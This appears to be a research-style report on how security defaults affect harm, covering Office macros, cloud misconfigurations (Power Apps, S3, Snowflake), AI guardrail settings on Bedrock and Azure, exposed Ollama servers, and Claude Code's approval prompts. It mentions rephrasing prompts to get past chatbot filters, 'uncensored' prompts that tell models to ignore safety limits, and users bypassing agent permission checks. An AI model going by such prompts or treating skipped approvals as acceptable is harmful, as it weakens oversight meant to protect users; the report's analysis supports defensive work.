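Proofpoint's campaign counts suggest that attacks increased overall rather than falling by two-thirds. Campaigns with container or shortcut files rose from about 70 in October 2021 to nearly 200 in June 2022. Adding macro campaigns brings the totals to about 140 and about 215. These totals are rough because one campaign can use several methods and campaigns vary in size.

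Microsoft closed part of the container loophole in November 2022, and attackers changed methods again. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* describes a move to web-page attachments that smuggle in malicious code, and then to PDF files. One group that had relied almost entirely on macros tried as many as six methods in a month. Experimenting takes criminals time and money, and Check Point Research hoped it would drive some less skilled ones out of business. That may have happened, but Proofpoint counted campaigns and IBM counted emails, and neither count measures how many computers attackers infected.

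Attackers have moved far from sending malicious software by email. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that malicious software made up only 4–6% of harmful email attachments and similar payloads between April and June 2026, while the other 94–96% tried to steal passwords, often with fake sign-in pages. Scam calls through Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and meeting program, reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June. Much else changed in those four years, so the macro default can account for only part of this shift.

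Extra steps also offer limited protection against a newer method called *ClickFix*, in which a criminal persuades people to copy malicious code and paste it into their own computers. This takes more than one click, as unblocking a macro does, but people still do it when somebody guides them through the steps. According to SC Media's summary of Microsoft's 2025 security report, ClickFix accounted for 47% of attackers' initial break-ins, ahead of phishing at 35%.

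Password guessing still made up more than 97% of attacks on sign-in systems in the spring of 2025, according to Microsoft (2025). MFA defeats most of these attacks, but attackers probably keep trying because so many accounts still don't have it. Where MFA is in place, some attackers now steal the digital token that a user receives after signing in, or target the accounts that programs use. These methods make up under 3% of attacks, but that figure is a poor guide to the damage they do, because guessing a million passwords takes little effort and most guesses fail.

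If criminals switch methods, a new default can reduce total break-ins much less than it reduces the kind it targets. Suppose, for example, that criminals break into 100 companies a month, 60 of them through macros, and a new default stops 54 of those 60. Macro break-ins fall by 90%, but if the criminals get into 36 of the 54 companies by another route, total break-ins fall by only 18%, from 100 to 82.

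Guardrails face the same problem with people who are determined to get harmful output. If the garden chain's chatbot blocks a question about poisoning a dog, the person asking can rephrase it or try a chatbot whose vendor leaves the filter off by default. The vendor that turned its filter on would record fewer harmful replies even if the person got the answer elsewhere. Less of the filter's benefit should be lost for harm that nobody was seeking, such as dangerous advice given in reply to a customer's innocent question, because that customer has no reason to look for a way around the filter.

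## Do cloud data exposures come from bad defaults or from customers' changes?

A criminal has to steal a password or trick somebody to get past the sign-in checks and macro blocks described in the previous section. Many cloud leaks take less effort, because a setting lets anyone who finds the right web address read the data. Security companies often explain such leaks by citing the research firm Gartner's prediction that "99% of cloud security failures will be the customer's fault". Vendors' defaults would have little to do with these leaks if "fault" meant that customers had changed a safe setting.

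### Where the 99% comes from

*Is the Cloud Secure?* (Panetta, 2019), on Gartner's website, gives the figure as a prediction through 2025, without supporting data or a method. Gartner had been making similar predictions for some time. Its forecast for 2016 and beyond put the customers' share at 95% through 2020, according to Solutions Review's *95 Percent of Future Cloud Security Failures Will Be the Customer’s Fault*. CIS's *Cloud Security and the Shared Responsibility Model* (2020) quotes "at least 95%" through 2022. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud Security Posture Management Insight*, which promotes tools for finding misconfigurations, quotes "at least 99%" through 2023. A slide in Gartner's *You've Got Cloud Security All Wrong* (2020) leaves the last two digits of the year blank.

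Gartner's reason for the original forecast, quoted in TechRadar's *The public cloud is not safe*, was that only a small percentage of incidents had come from vulnerabilities that were the provider's fault. That may well be right, but an unsafe default isn't a vulnerability in this sense, because the product is working as its vendor designed it. If everything else counts as the customer's fault, so does the harm from a bad default. Panetta writes that in nearly all cases the user "fails to manage the controls", which could describe a customer who switched off a protection or one who never opened the settings.

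A month later the prediction had become firmer. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported it as a Gartner estimate that "human error" would cause 99% of failures.

The percentage is also a poor measure of customers' behavior, because it depends on the provider's performance too. If customers cause 95 of a cloud's 100 security failures a year and the provider then prevents four of the other five, the customers' share rises from 95% to about 99%, although no customer has become more careless. Under the usual "shared responsibility model", as CIS explains, the provider handles some security tasks and the customer handles the rest. In *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021), Security Boulevard asks who has more money, knowledge and people for the difficult tasks, "those who built it or those who use it?"

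### What Verizon counts as a misconfiguration

Unlike Gartner's forecast, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) counts breaches that have happened. Almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and investigators, supplied the data. Of 22,624 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, Verizon put 1,750, or about 8%, in a group called "Miscellaneous Errors". The most common errors in the group include misconfiguration, sending data to the wrong person and losing data. Misconfiguration, as Verizon uses the word in this group, therefore accounts for less than 8% of the breaches.

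This makes it hard to equate "the customer's fault" with "misconfiguration", as the marketing often does. It doesn't refute Gartner, whose figure covered only cloud failures and could include a customer's stolen password or unpatched software. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) cites a Google Cloud estimate that 44.5% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability.

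The errors group made up 25% of breaches in Verizon's 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Better defaults may not explain the decline, because the share also falls when other kinds of breach become more common, and Verizon's contributors change from year to year. In the 2024 edition, Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors* attributed a fivefold rise in error breaches partly to partners sharing more data. It put misconfiguration at about 10%, probably of the errors group, which would be about 2.5% of all breaches.

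Verizon defines a misconfiguration as someone putting a data store on the internet "without applying appropriate access controls", and an error as anything "done (or left undone) incorrectly or inadvertently". A company that removed a password requirement and one that never added a password would both qualify. Verizon also lists an insider as the responsible party in 100% of error breaches, usually a developer, an administrator or an ordinary user, and does not list the vendor who chose the setting.

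Verizon counts an exposure as a breach only if there is confirmation that an unauthorised party obtained the information, so many exposures are not counted as breaches. Security researchers find most of the misconfigured data stores. Verizon acknowledges that nobody knows how often someone else had already found and copied the data.

The only way to learn about defaults is to check what the vendor shipped in individual cases. The table covers Microsoft's app-building tool Power Apps, Amazon's file storage service S3 and the data storage company Snowflake. The last column is a guess based on Verizon's definitions.

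| Case | Setting as shipped | What the affected customers did | Probable category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Apps, 2021 | Access check off | Published data and left the check off | Misconfiguration |
| Amazon S3 | Private | Opened the storage to the public | Misconfiguration |
| Snowflake, 2024 | Extra sign-in check available but off | Left it off | Hacking with stolen passwords |

### Power Apps: a harmful default left in place

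Power Apps lets people with little programming experience build business applications and public websites, which Microsoft called portals. Portals displayed database records in lists. Developers could also publish a list as a data feed for other programs to read.

According to UpGuard's *By Design* (2021), the database tables blocked anonymous visitors by default, but that protection didn't apply to a list unless the developer switched on "Enable Table Permissions" for it. This option was off by default and appeared on a different settings tab from the feed. A developer who turned on the feed and changed nothing else made the list readable to anyone who typed "/_odata" after the portal's address.

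The feed was initially off, so even this harmful default exposed records only after a customer turned the feed on. Because the customer published the data and Microsoft left the check off, each could accurately blame the other. By the first section's counterfactual test, the leaks still depended heavily on the default. If Microsoft had shipped the check switched on, turning on the feed would not have exposed the records unless the developer had also loosened the permissions.

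An analyst at UpGuard, a security company, found the first leaking portal in May 2021. UpGuard then found over a thousand open lists on a few hundred portals. Some were harmless, such as the clinic addresses that a vaccination website is supposed to publish. But UpGuard notified 47 organisations that had exposed personal information, in a total of 38 million records. These organisations included American Airlines, Ford and Indiana's health department. The trucking company J.B. Hunt had exposed more than 250,000 records with what looked like Social Security numbers.

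The 38 million figure counts records, and one person can have more than one. Indiana's two main lists, for example, had about 1.09 million records on roughly 750,000 people. The exposed records were also not necessarily stolen. Indiana's officials used Microsoft's access logs to confirm that only UpGuard had accessed the state's data.

Carelessness does not convincingly explain these exposures. Several government bodies told UpGuard that they had reviewed the security of their applications without noticing the problem. Microsoft's documentation warned that the feeds could be public, yet Microsoft's own staff had also left portals open, including one with the details of 332,000 people on its global payroll.

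UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June 2021. Microsoft closed the case five days later because it considered the behaviour "by design". After the story broke, a Microsoft representative said that only a small subset of customers had configured their portals this way and that the main design tool had strong privacy settings by default (Jercich, *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*). Microsoft may be right about the small subset, but neither company published how many portals had feeds or how many of their developers had switched the check on, which we would need to know to judge the claim.

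UpGuard's Greg Pollock said that cloud providers are responsible for safe default settings, according to JURIST's *Report exposes data leak of 38M records from Microsoft portal* (2021). Indiana accused UpGuard of accessing its data improperly. Robert Keblusek, who worked for a Microsoft partner company, told CRN that "you've got to protect users from themselves" (*Microsoft Makes Power Apps Changes Following ‘Sensitive Data’ Exposure*), which supports a safer default but still blames the users. ITPro's *Microsoft Power Apps misconfiguration exposes 38 million records* used the standard term, "misconfiguration". UpGuard put "default permissions" in the title of its report but also wrote that Indiana had "misconfigured" its portal.

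Microsoft then turned table permissions on by default for new portals and released a tool that finds open lists in existing ones. Developers can still allow anonymous access, and some have allowed too much. Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Power Pages Data Exposure Reviewed* describes several million sensitive records exposed to the internet on Power Pages, the successor to the portals, counting only those found in authorised testing. With table permissions on by default, later leaks are more likely to come from access that somebody granted, though they would probably still be reported as misconfigurations.

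### Amazon S3: a safe default undone

Amazon S3 customers keep their files in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, buckets have always been private by default. When a company's files are public, somebody at the company has changed a permission or run code that changed it.

Some of the changes are hard to explain as deliberate. *Stratosphere* (2023) describes a scan of storage buckets on three clouds. The researchers could read the permissions of about a quarter of Amazon's public buckets and a fifth of Google's. Among those, 13% of Amazon's and 6% of Google's let strangers add or delete files. The researchers also found 636 private Amazon buckets that let anyone change their permissions, so a stranger could have made them public.

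Most public buckets are probably not leaks. Companies use them to host things like website images. The security company Tenable scanned cloud storage between October 2024 and March 2025 and found sensitive data in nearly one in ten public buckets, CIO Dive reports. About nine in ten held nothing that Tenable classed as sensitive, and the customers who made them public may have had good reasons.

In 2018 AWS added a feature called Block Public Access, which rejects attempts to make a bucket public while the feature is on. According to AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), it was on by default for buckets that customers created by hand on AWS's website, but not for those they created with code. In April 2023 AWS extended the default to all new buckets (AWS 2023). A customer who wants a public bucket now has to remove the block before granting access.

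New buckets were private before and after this change. AWS added a step to overriding that default, as Microsoft did with macros. The extra step should prevent accidents, such as a programmer pasting in a permission without understanding it, but not deliberate publication. AWS also left existing buckets as they were.

The share of public buckets has barely changed since. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) is based on data from thousands of organisations that use the company's monitoring products.

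| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| S3 buckets with a public access block | 73% | 79% |
| S3 buckets that are public | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| Azure storage containers that are public | 5% | 2.6% |

The block spread to another 6% of S3 buckets, but it seems that most of these were private buckets that nobody was going to open, and that the public ones stayed public. Since a blocked bucket can't be public, the figures imply that about 5.6% of unblocked buckets were public in 2023 and 7% in 2024.

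The new default may still have reduced harm. Datadog published its 2023 figure in November, seven months after AWS changed the default, so the 1.5% may already include some of the benefit. The block may also have prevented accidental exposures among new buckets while older buckets stayed public. And a bucket of logos affects the percentage as much as a bucket of hospital patient records, so the default could have prevented a few very harmful leaks without changing the percentage much.

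Microsoft began blocking public access by default for Azure storage accounts created after November 2023, and Datadog thinks this likely explains why the share of containers that are public fell from 5% to 2.6%. The timing fits better than it does for S3, but the fall is surprisingly large for a rule that covers only new accounts. If nobody had closed an old public container, the total number of containers would have had to nearly double in about a year. Customers may have been creating and deleting containers that quickly, or they may have closed old ones for other reasons. Datadog's customer base may also have changed.

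By 2025, the use of public access blocks was levelling off, according to Datadog. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, notes that AWS's 2023 default does not cover older buckets and that public storage was still leaking medical records, database backups and financial records. AWS could block public access to all older buckets, but that would break every website that relies on a public one. The new default will therefore have little effect on older buckets until customers close or replace them.

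### Snowflake: a protection offered but not on

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In the spring of 2024, a criminal group signed in to many of its customers' accounts with real usernames and passwords. According to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*, the group had collected them from the records of *infostealers*, malicious programs that copy passwords from infected computers. Some of the passwords dated back to 2020, according to the security company Aviatrix. They still worked because nobody had changed them, and the accounts did not require multifactor authentication (MFA), so a username and password were enough to sign in.

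Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, said the group had entered the accounts of over 100 customers, Computer Weekly reports. About 165 organisations may have been exposed. One was Ticketmaster, and criminals offered for sale what they claimed were 560 million of its records, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake introduces mandatory multifactor authentication following recent cyberattacks* (2024).

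Mandiant traced every case it investigated to the customer's poor security. Snowflake said the cause was not a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its product, according to ThreatDown's *Snowflake “breach” looks like 165 individual incidents*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* (2025) classifies the case as insufficient identity and access management. By these accounts, Snowflake's systems worked as intended and the customers had failed to use a protection available to them.

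But customers had less control over that protection than this suggests. ITPro's *New Snowflake security policies mean admins can now enforce mandatory MFA* reports that Snowflake first let administrators require MFA of all their users in July 2024. That was about two months after the thefts came to light, and before then administrators seem to have had no Snowflake setting to require it. Snowflake could also have expected few people to choose MFA themselves, since less than 2% of Microsoft's business users had done so when it was free but optional.

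Snowflake's chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, conceded within weeks that "we have to do something about this", according to Channel Insider's *Snowflake Data Breach Sparks MFA Enforcement Urgency*. Snowflake then made MFA the default for all human users in accounts created from October 2024. The new default would not have helped any of the companies whose data the group had stolen, because their accounts were older. To cover existing accounts, Snowflake announced that it would block password-only sign-ins by November 2025, which goes beyond a default because customers can't opt out.

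MFA by default would probably have prevented most of the thefts. In Meyer and colleagues' study of Microsoft accounts, MFA stopped 98.6% of attackers who already had the password. Snowflake's customers may differ from Microsoft's, and the attackers might have found another way into some accounts. But they relied on old passwords that anybody could collect.

Other customers leave protections off even when they could turn them on without disruption. Servers that companies rent from AWS can get temporary passwords from an internal service, and attackers have stolen these passwords by exploiting the older version of that service. A newer version is much harder to exploit, but for years customers had to enforce it themselves. In 2024, only 32% of servers in Datadog's sample enforced the newer version, although 70% had used only that version in the previous two weeks. The owners of at least 38%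 of the servers could therefore have blocked the older version without breaking anything.

Forty-two percent of servers less than two weeks old enforced it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. AWS had started enforcing it in a popular version of its server software, which Datadog names as one of several reasons for the improvement.

Customers do turn on some protections that vendors leave off. AWS ships Amazon EKS, its service for managing groups of servers, without audit logs, but nearly three-quarters of the installations in Datadog's sample had them. Other optional protections can stay neglected long after somebody detects the problem. Verizon tracked cloud accounts at companies that supply other businesses and found that only 23% of them had completely fixed missing or weak multi-factor authentication. For weak passwords and excessive permissions, it took nearly eight months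 for half of the problems to disappear.

### Reading a misconfiguration statistic

The number of leaks caused by misconfiguration doesn't show whether vendors or customers should act, let alone who should be legally responsible. If a security company reports 100 such leaks in a year and all of them were like Power Apps, a safer default might have prevented most of them. But they could also all be like S3, where customers overrode a default that was already safe. Xu and colleagues' study of configuration errors shows that researchers can distinguish these cases if they record the original setting. In that study, the share of errors from unchanged defaults varied so much between programs that the answer for one product is a poor guess for another.

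If customers' changes cause most leaks, that can be a sign that the default works. S3 buckets start out private, so practically every exposed bucket is one that a customer opened, and a count of causes would attribute close to 100% of leaks to customers. That count would leave out the leaks that the private default prevented. If AWS had made buckets public by default, there would presumably be far more leaks, and customers would have caused a smaller share of them.

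Misconfiguration counts also leave out cases like Snowflake's, and these may be the larger group. Stolen passwords played a part in 36% of the 19,550 breaches for which Verizon lists the attackers' methods, or about 7,000. Suppose MFA by default would have prevented one in ten of those, or about 700. Suppose also that 600 of the 1,750 breaches involving error were misconfigurations, and that half of those came from defaults that customers had left unchanged. Safer defaults could then have prevented at most 300 of them. The one in ten, the 600 and the half are invented, but they illustrate how most of the harm from weak defaults could come from breaches that aren't counted as misconfigurations.

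Records of AI incidents will have the same problem, whether a chatbot gave harmful replies or strangers could reach an AI notebook or self-hosted model server. For example, an investigator might write that a chatbot's "content filter was off". The filter is off by default on current Gemini models, but a deployer using an OpenAI text model on Azure would have had to apply to Microsoft for permission to turn it off.

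## How often do AI deployers leave, tighten or loosen the settings?

Nobody seems to have published figures that answer this question directly, such as the share of Azure chatbots that still run Microsoft's medium filter or the share of Gemini applications that leave the filter off. There also doesn't seem to be a study that counts the safety thresholds in public code. Microsoft and Google could presumably calculate these shares from their own records, as Microsoft did for sign-in checks. The closest available evidence on content guardrails is a count of companies on one cloud platform that have configured any guardrail at all.

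Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) found that 57.1% of Orca customers using Amazon Bedrock, which has no guardrail by default, had not configured one. Orca, which sells cloud security software, examined the production systems of more than 1,200 customers between April and June 2026.

The other 42.9% had overridden the default in at least one place. That is about twice the 20% of deployers who always switch the filter on in the first section's worked example, but the share of applications with a guardrail is probably lower. Orca counts organisations, so a company with a guardrail for one of its ten chatbots would presumably count as having configured one. Some of the guardrails may also never have been attached to an application. On the other hand, some of the 57.1% may use a separate filter, such as Llama Guard, that Orca did not count. It is also impossible to tell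 from the configuration whether a company decided against a guardrail or never considered one.

The Bedrock group is also much smaller than 1,200. Orca found 786 Bedrock agents and puts the average at roughly 15 per organisation using Bedrock, which would mean only about 50 organisations. With a sample that small, the true share without a guardrail could plausibly be from 43% to 71%.

AWS released organisation-wide guardrails only that April, so Orca's data can reflect little of their effect. AWS had already made it easier to start using a model without a guardrail. Since October 2025, anyone with the right permissions has had access to all Bedrock models by default, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*.

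Even companies with a guardrail may have little control over who can loosen it. Orca's most frequent AI-related alert is for roles with unauthorised permissions over Bedrock guardrails. Most of the affected organisations do not use Bedrock, so they probably granted these permissions by accident through overly broad access rules.

### What surveys add

Survey results vary widely with the question asked. TechInformed describes a survey in which only 17% of organisations had broadly deployed controls such as "input validation, output filtering and tool-use authorization" across their AI applications. In Pynt's *GenAI Application Security Report*, a security vendor's survey with 250 responses, 54% had "fully deployed" security for language models. A company that relies entirely on the model's own refusals might reasonably claim to have "LLM security" even though it has no output filtering.

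Neither figure distinguishes deployers who chose their settings from those who kept the defaults. A deployer on Azure who has never opened the settings could truthfully report filtering both inputs and outputs.

Respondents may also be too confident. Harness' *The State of Agent DLC 2026* (2026) found that organisations with AI agents reported confidence "in the mid-70s" in every area it asked about, including security and testing, but lacked the controls to justify it in most of them. In the survey TechInformed describes, 56% of companies had no formal process for testing the security of their generative AI applications, or tested only occasionally, so they are unlikely to know what their filters miss.

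Many deployers evidently use the system prompt to configure how the model behaves. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which uses records from more than a thousand customers, estimates that system prompts made up 69% of the text they sent to models in March 2026. The figure partly reflects repetition, because applications usually send the same instructions with every request. Datadog gives no figure for guardrails, so its data don't show whether these deployers also look at the filter.

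Datadog's customers were also slow to retire old models. GPT-4o was still the most common model in the March 2026 records, long after newer ones had appeared. A new default that a vendor ties to new models, as Google did, may therefore take a long time to reach existing applications.

### Access settings around the model

Researchers have better data on the settings that control access to AI systems. Users of Amazon SageMaker, a service for building and training models, often work in notebooks, which are online workspaces for code and data. By default, a notebook gives its user root access, or full control of the machine it runs on. Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* found that 91% of organisations using SageMaker had at least one notebook with this default. An attacker who got into such a notebook could change every file on it.

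The equivalent figure for Google's Vertex AI notebooks was 77%, the share of organisations with at least one notebook running under the default account of Compute Engine, Google's server-rental service. That account has more permissions than a notebook needs. Tenable compares this to the game Jenga, because cloud companies build one service on top of another and the upper one inherits risky defaults from the one below.

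Neither number is a retention rate for notebooks, because one forgotten notebook is enough to put a whole organisation in the count. Suppose every organisation has *n* notebooks and each notebook independently keeps the default with probability *p*. The share of organisations with at least one on the default is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows what *p* would have to be to produce Tenable's figures.

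| Notebooks per organisation | Share of SageMaker notebooks with root access | Share of Vertex AI notebooks on the default account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 77% |
| 5 | 38% | 25% |
| 10 | 21% | 14% |
| 20 | 11% | 7% |

The true rates are probably higher than the lower rows suggest, because notebooks in one company are not independent. Colleagues copy each other's setups, and an administrator may set a rule for everybody. If every company treated all its notebooks alike, and all companies had the same number, the rate for SageMaker notebooks would be 91%. Tenable's press release for the report, *Research Reveals Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* (2025), makes this uncertainty easy to miss because it leaves out "at least one" when it gives the 77%.

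The remaining organisations are better evidence of tightening, since they had no notebook with the default. They made up 9% of Tenable's sample for root access on SageMaker. In Orca's data, they rose from 2% in its 2024 report to 24.2% in 2026. Orca attributes the increase to companies that set out to fix the problem, though its mix of customers may also have changed.

It is harder to accept Orca's headline claim that 80% of organisations using SageMaker keep all five of its main insecure defaults. Orca's own table shows that only 47.9% keep the older temporary-password service for servers, which is one of the five. If both figures describe the same organisations, no more than 47.9% can have kept all five.

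The nearest comparison for Azure's content filter is how the same customers handle access to OpenAI's models. Orca found that 94.1% of organisations using Azure OpenAI still allowed programs to sign in with a fixed key, although Microsoft has been moving customers away from keys for several years. Many of these customers have probably never changed the content filter either, though complaints from blocked users may have led some to do so.

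Deployers may also pay more attention to systems that serve the public. Orca reports that 98.4% of organisations with SageMaker notebooks had not set up their own encryption keys for them. For the settings of the "endpoints" that run finished models, the figure was only 8.3%. The exact numbers are uncertain, because Orca elsewhere gives 78.3% for what looks like the same notebook setting. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that notebooks are a poor guide to how deployers configure a live chatbot.

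### Ollama: a safe default that many installations lose

Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own computer or a rented server. A standard installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Yet SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama hosts that anyone on the internet could reach at some point during 293 days. Either the owners or the packages they installed had changed this safe default to a dangerous setting.

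Ollama has no built-in login, so no second default protected these hosts. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), users have been asking for a login since October 2023. In September 2024 Ollama's founder turned down a contributor's working code for one and suggested placing a proxy, a separate program that can check passwords, in front of Ollama. The database Redis had a similar problem, but since 2016 it has refused outside connections unless the owner explicitly allows them.

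A second barrier seems to matter a great deal. Marr, an engineer at the security company Intruder, searched for AI software on hosts with names such as "ai" and "llm". Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, gives these counts:

| Software | Exposed to the internet | Open without a login | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | More than 5,200 | 1,652 | About 32% |
| Langflow, for building agents | More than 300 | 25 | About 8% |
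| Flowise, for building agents | More than 2,650 | 92 | About 3% |
| Open WebUI, a chat interface | More than 12,000 | 24 | About 0.2% |

All these owners had put their software within reach of strangers, but nearly all the Open WebUI installations had a login. The Open WebUI owners may have been more careful, but it probably matters more that Ollama users have to add a login with other software.

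### How many Ollama hosts are exposed?

The 175,108 hosts were not all exposed at the same time, and SentinelLABS saw 36% of them only once. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet almost every day for a year and found 152,137 addresses in total, but only 13,254 a day on average. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. One computer can also be counted several times if its internet provider gives it a new address.

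Newer counts are higher. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found over 25,000 hosts in April 2026 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a warning about a security flaw in Ollama, reported about 300,000 in May.

| Source | Date or period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 hosts seen at least once |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 addresses seen at least once |
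| Xu and colleagues | 13 February 2026 | 16,059 addresses on that day |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 open installations |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 hosts |
| Cyera | May 2026 | About 300,000 installations |

These sources must have counted different things, because exposure cannot have grown nearly twentyfold between February and May. Cyera's figure may include hosts that were online at different times, like the two largest counts before it.

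The 22-fold rise that insecurestack reports also looks exaggerated, and real growth was probably closer to twofold. The same Shodan search had found 1,139 hosts in September 2025, and insecurestack argues that better indexing alone cannot explain the increase since then. But Xu and colleagues' daily count stayed above 10,000 throughout 2025, apart from a few days with faulty scans, so Shodan must have missed about nine in ten exposed hosts in September.

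None of these counts gives a retention rate, because a scan cannot find installations that stayed local. The 16,059 exposed Ollama addresses would be 1.6% of a million installations, but 16% of 100,000.

### Who opened them?

Some owners may not have knowingly made the single configuration change that SentinelLABS says leads to exposure. Many people run Ollama through Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. According to Xu and colleagues, the official Docker version of Ollama accepts connections from any network, unlike the standard installation. The usual command for starting it also connects Ollama's port, the numbered channel it listens on, to every network the computer is on.

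Ollama itself published that command when it announced its Docker version. Docker warns in its documentation that publishing ports this way is "insecure by default", and shows how to limit a port to one address. Somebody who pastes Ollama's command unchanged can end up with an open server, unless a firewall blocks outside traffic. That person is a passive deployer, but in a survey of exposed hosts they would appear to have overridden a safe default. Nobody has measured how many of the exposed hosts were set up this way.

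Other owners changed the setting on purpose. LeakIX points out that people often open Ollama to all networks so they can use it from a second computer, then never add a proxy.

Owners also rarely update Ollama once it is running. For each of five security fixes, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses running a version without it, and at most 2.9% had upgraded by the end of the study. Yet the share of all exposed installations without the most recent of these fixes fell from 61% to 41% in about two months, mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones ran newer software. Some of the machines behind the old addresses may have upgraded under a new address. Even so, if Ollama began requiring a login by default, the change would probably spread mostly through new installations, as the safer defaults at Snowflake and Amazon S3 did.

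Exposure alone does not show whether anyone loosened the model's safety instructions. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of those it saw, with standard "uncensored" prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety limits. The true number could be much higher, because SentinelLABS could count only prompts that were visible from outside and matched known templates. Even the true number would leave out people who chose a model with weak refusals in the first place.

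### Settings that a template or a coding assistant wrote

The "uncensored" prompts were standard texts, so many of their users had probably copied them. Other AI settings also spread by copying. TechSparx's *Self-hosting Ollama, in Docker, to support Local AI features* gives readers a setup file based on Ollama's Docker command. The file publishes Ollama's port, although this is marked as optional in a comment. Readers who paste the whole file will publish the port whether they need it or not.

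On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and code, the users kjch07 and noahabebe each posted a setup file called *ollama / Dockerfile*. The two files have the same comments and the same sequence of commands, including the line that opens Ollama to every network. That line may be right for both, since a program in a container often has to accept outside connections to be useful. But the two files may reflect a single decision by whoever wrote the original.

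Copied setup files can also weaken a login. Marr found AI projects whose sample files contained fixed passwords, so anyone who used a sample unchanged would have a password that strangers could look up. According to Xu and colleagues, AWS and DigitalOcean offer one-click packages that combine Ollama with Open WebUI. Whoever prepares such a package chooses the settings for every customer who installs it.

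An old default can remain in use after the vendor replaces it. SageMaker used to give storage buckets predictable names, which makes them easier for attackers to find, and AWS has since added random characters to the default names. Orca found that most organisations using SageMaker still had predictably named buckets, including organisations that had created buckets after the change. Orca does not explain why, but old scripts that specify the old name would have this effect.

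Coding assistants may now choose many of these settings. A third of the AI-using organisations in Orca's sample had one, GitHub Copilot. Orca cites a 2023 Stanford study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet rated their code as more secure. The assistants of 2023 were far weaker than today's, and the study did not look at guardrail settings. We found no measurements of which safety thresholds coding assistants set, or how often they add a guardrail without being asked.

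Suppose the garden chain's programmer asks an AI assistant to build the chatbot on a current Gemini model. If the assistant leaves out the safety settings, the adjustable filters stay off. If it follows Google's strict Python sample, the chatbot may refuse to answer the worried dog owner. The programmer may not notice either way, and thousands of others who use the same assistant could get the same result. Researchers could cheaply test which settings assistants choose by asking several of them to build the same chatbot many times and recording the settings in the code.

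## What happened when a coding agent's approval default was changed?

Programmers who use a coding agent see its main guardrail, the approval prompt, all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits the files in a software project and runs *shell commands*, typed instructions that can install a program, delete a folder or change a company's live database. Until August 2026, it asked users by default to approve every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes this default as "purposefully conservative", but it protected users only if they read the prompts.

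### Approving without reading

People who answer the same question dozens of times a day tend to stop thinking about it, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless. Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, has a classifier that reviews some of the agent's actions before they run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. The classifier can't get tired, yet it allows about 96% of those actions, nearly the same share that Claude Code's users approve.

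Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. The same people are evidently willing to say no when they read what they are shown. But a programmer may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design, while a request to run the project's tests should nearly always be approved.

Careful programmers seem to skim these prompts too. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 coding agent users. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Reviewing the finished code does not reveal every command the agent ran while writing it.

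### How users got rid of the prompts

Many users had stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules broad enough to have the same effect. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly half of active users had in effect switched the prompts off for shell commands, and in the second, about a quarter had.

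A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at some point.

Research on defaults suggests that a strict setting that keeps interrupting people would have this result. Most organisations kept Microsoft's strict sign-in default, but it interrupts people far less often than Claude Code, which could prompt a developer for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

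Experienced users skipped approval prompts more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The data covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so users with 750 sessions had averaged about five or more a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start, in which case the gap overstates how much individuals changed their habits.

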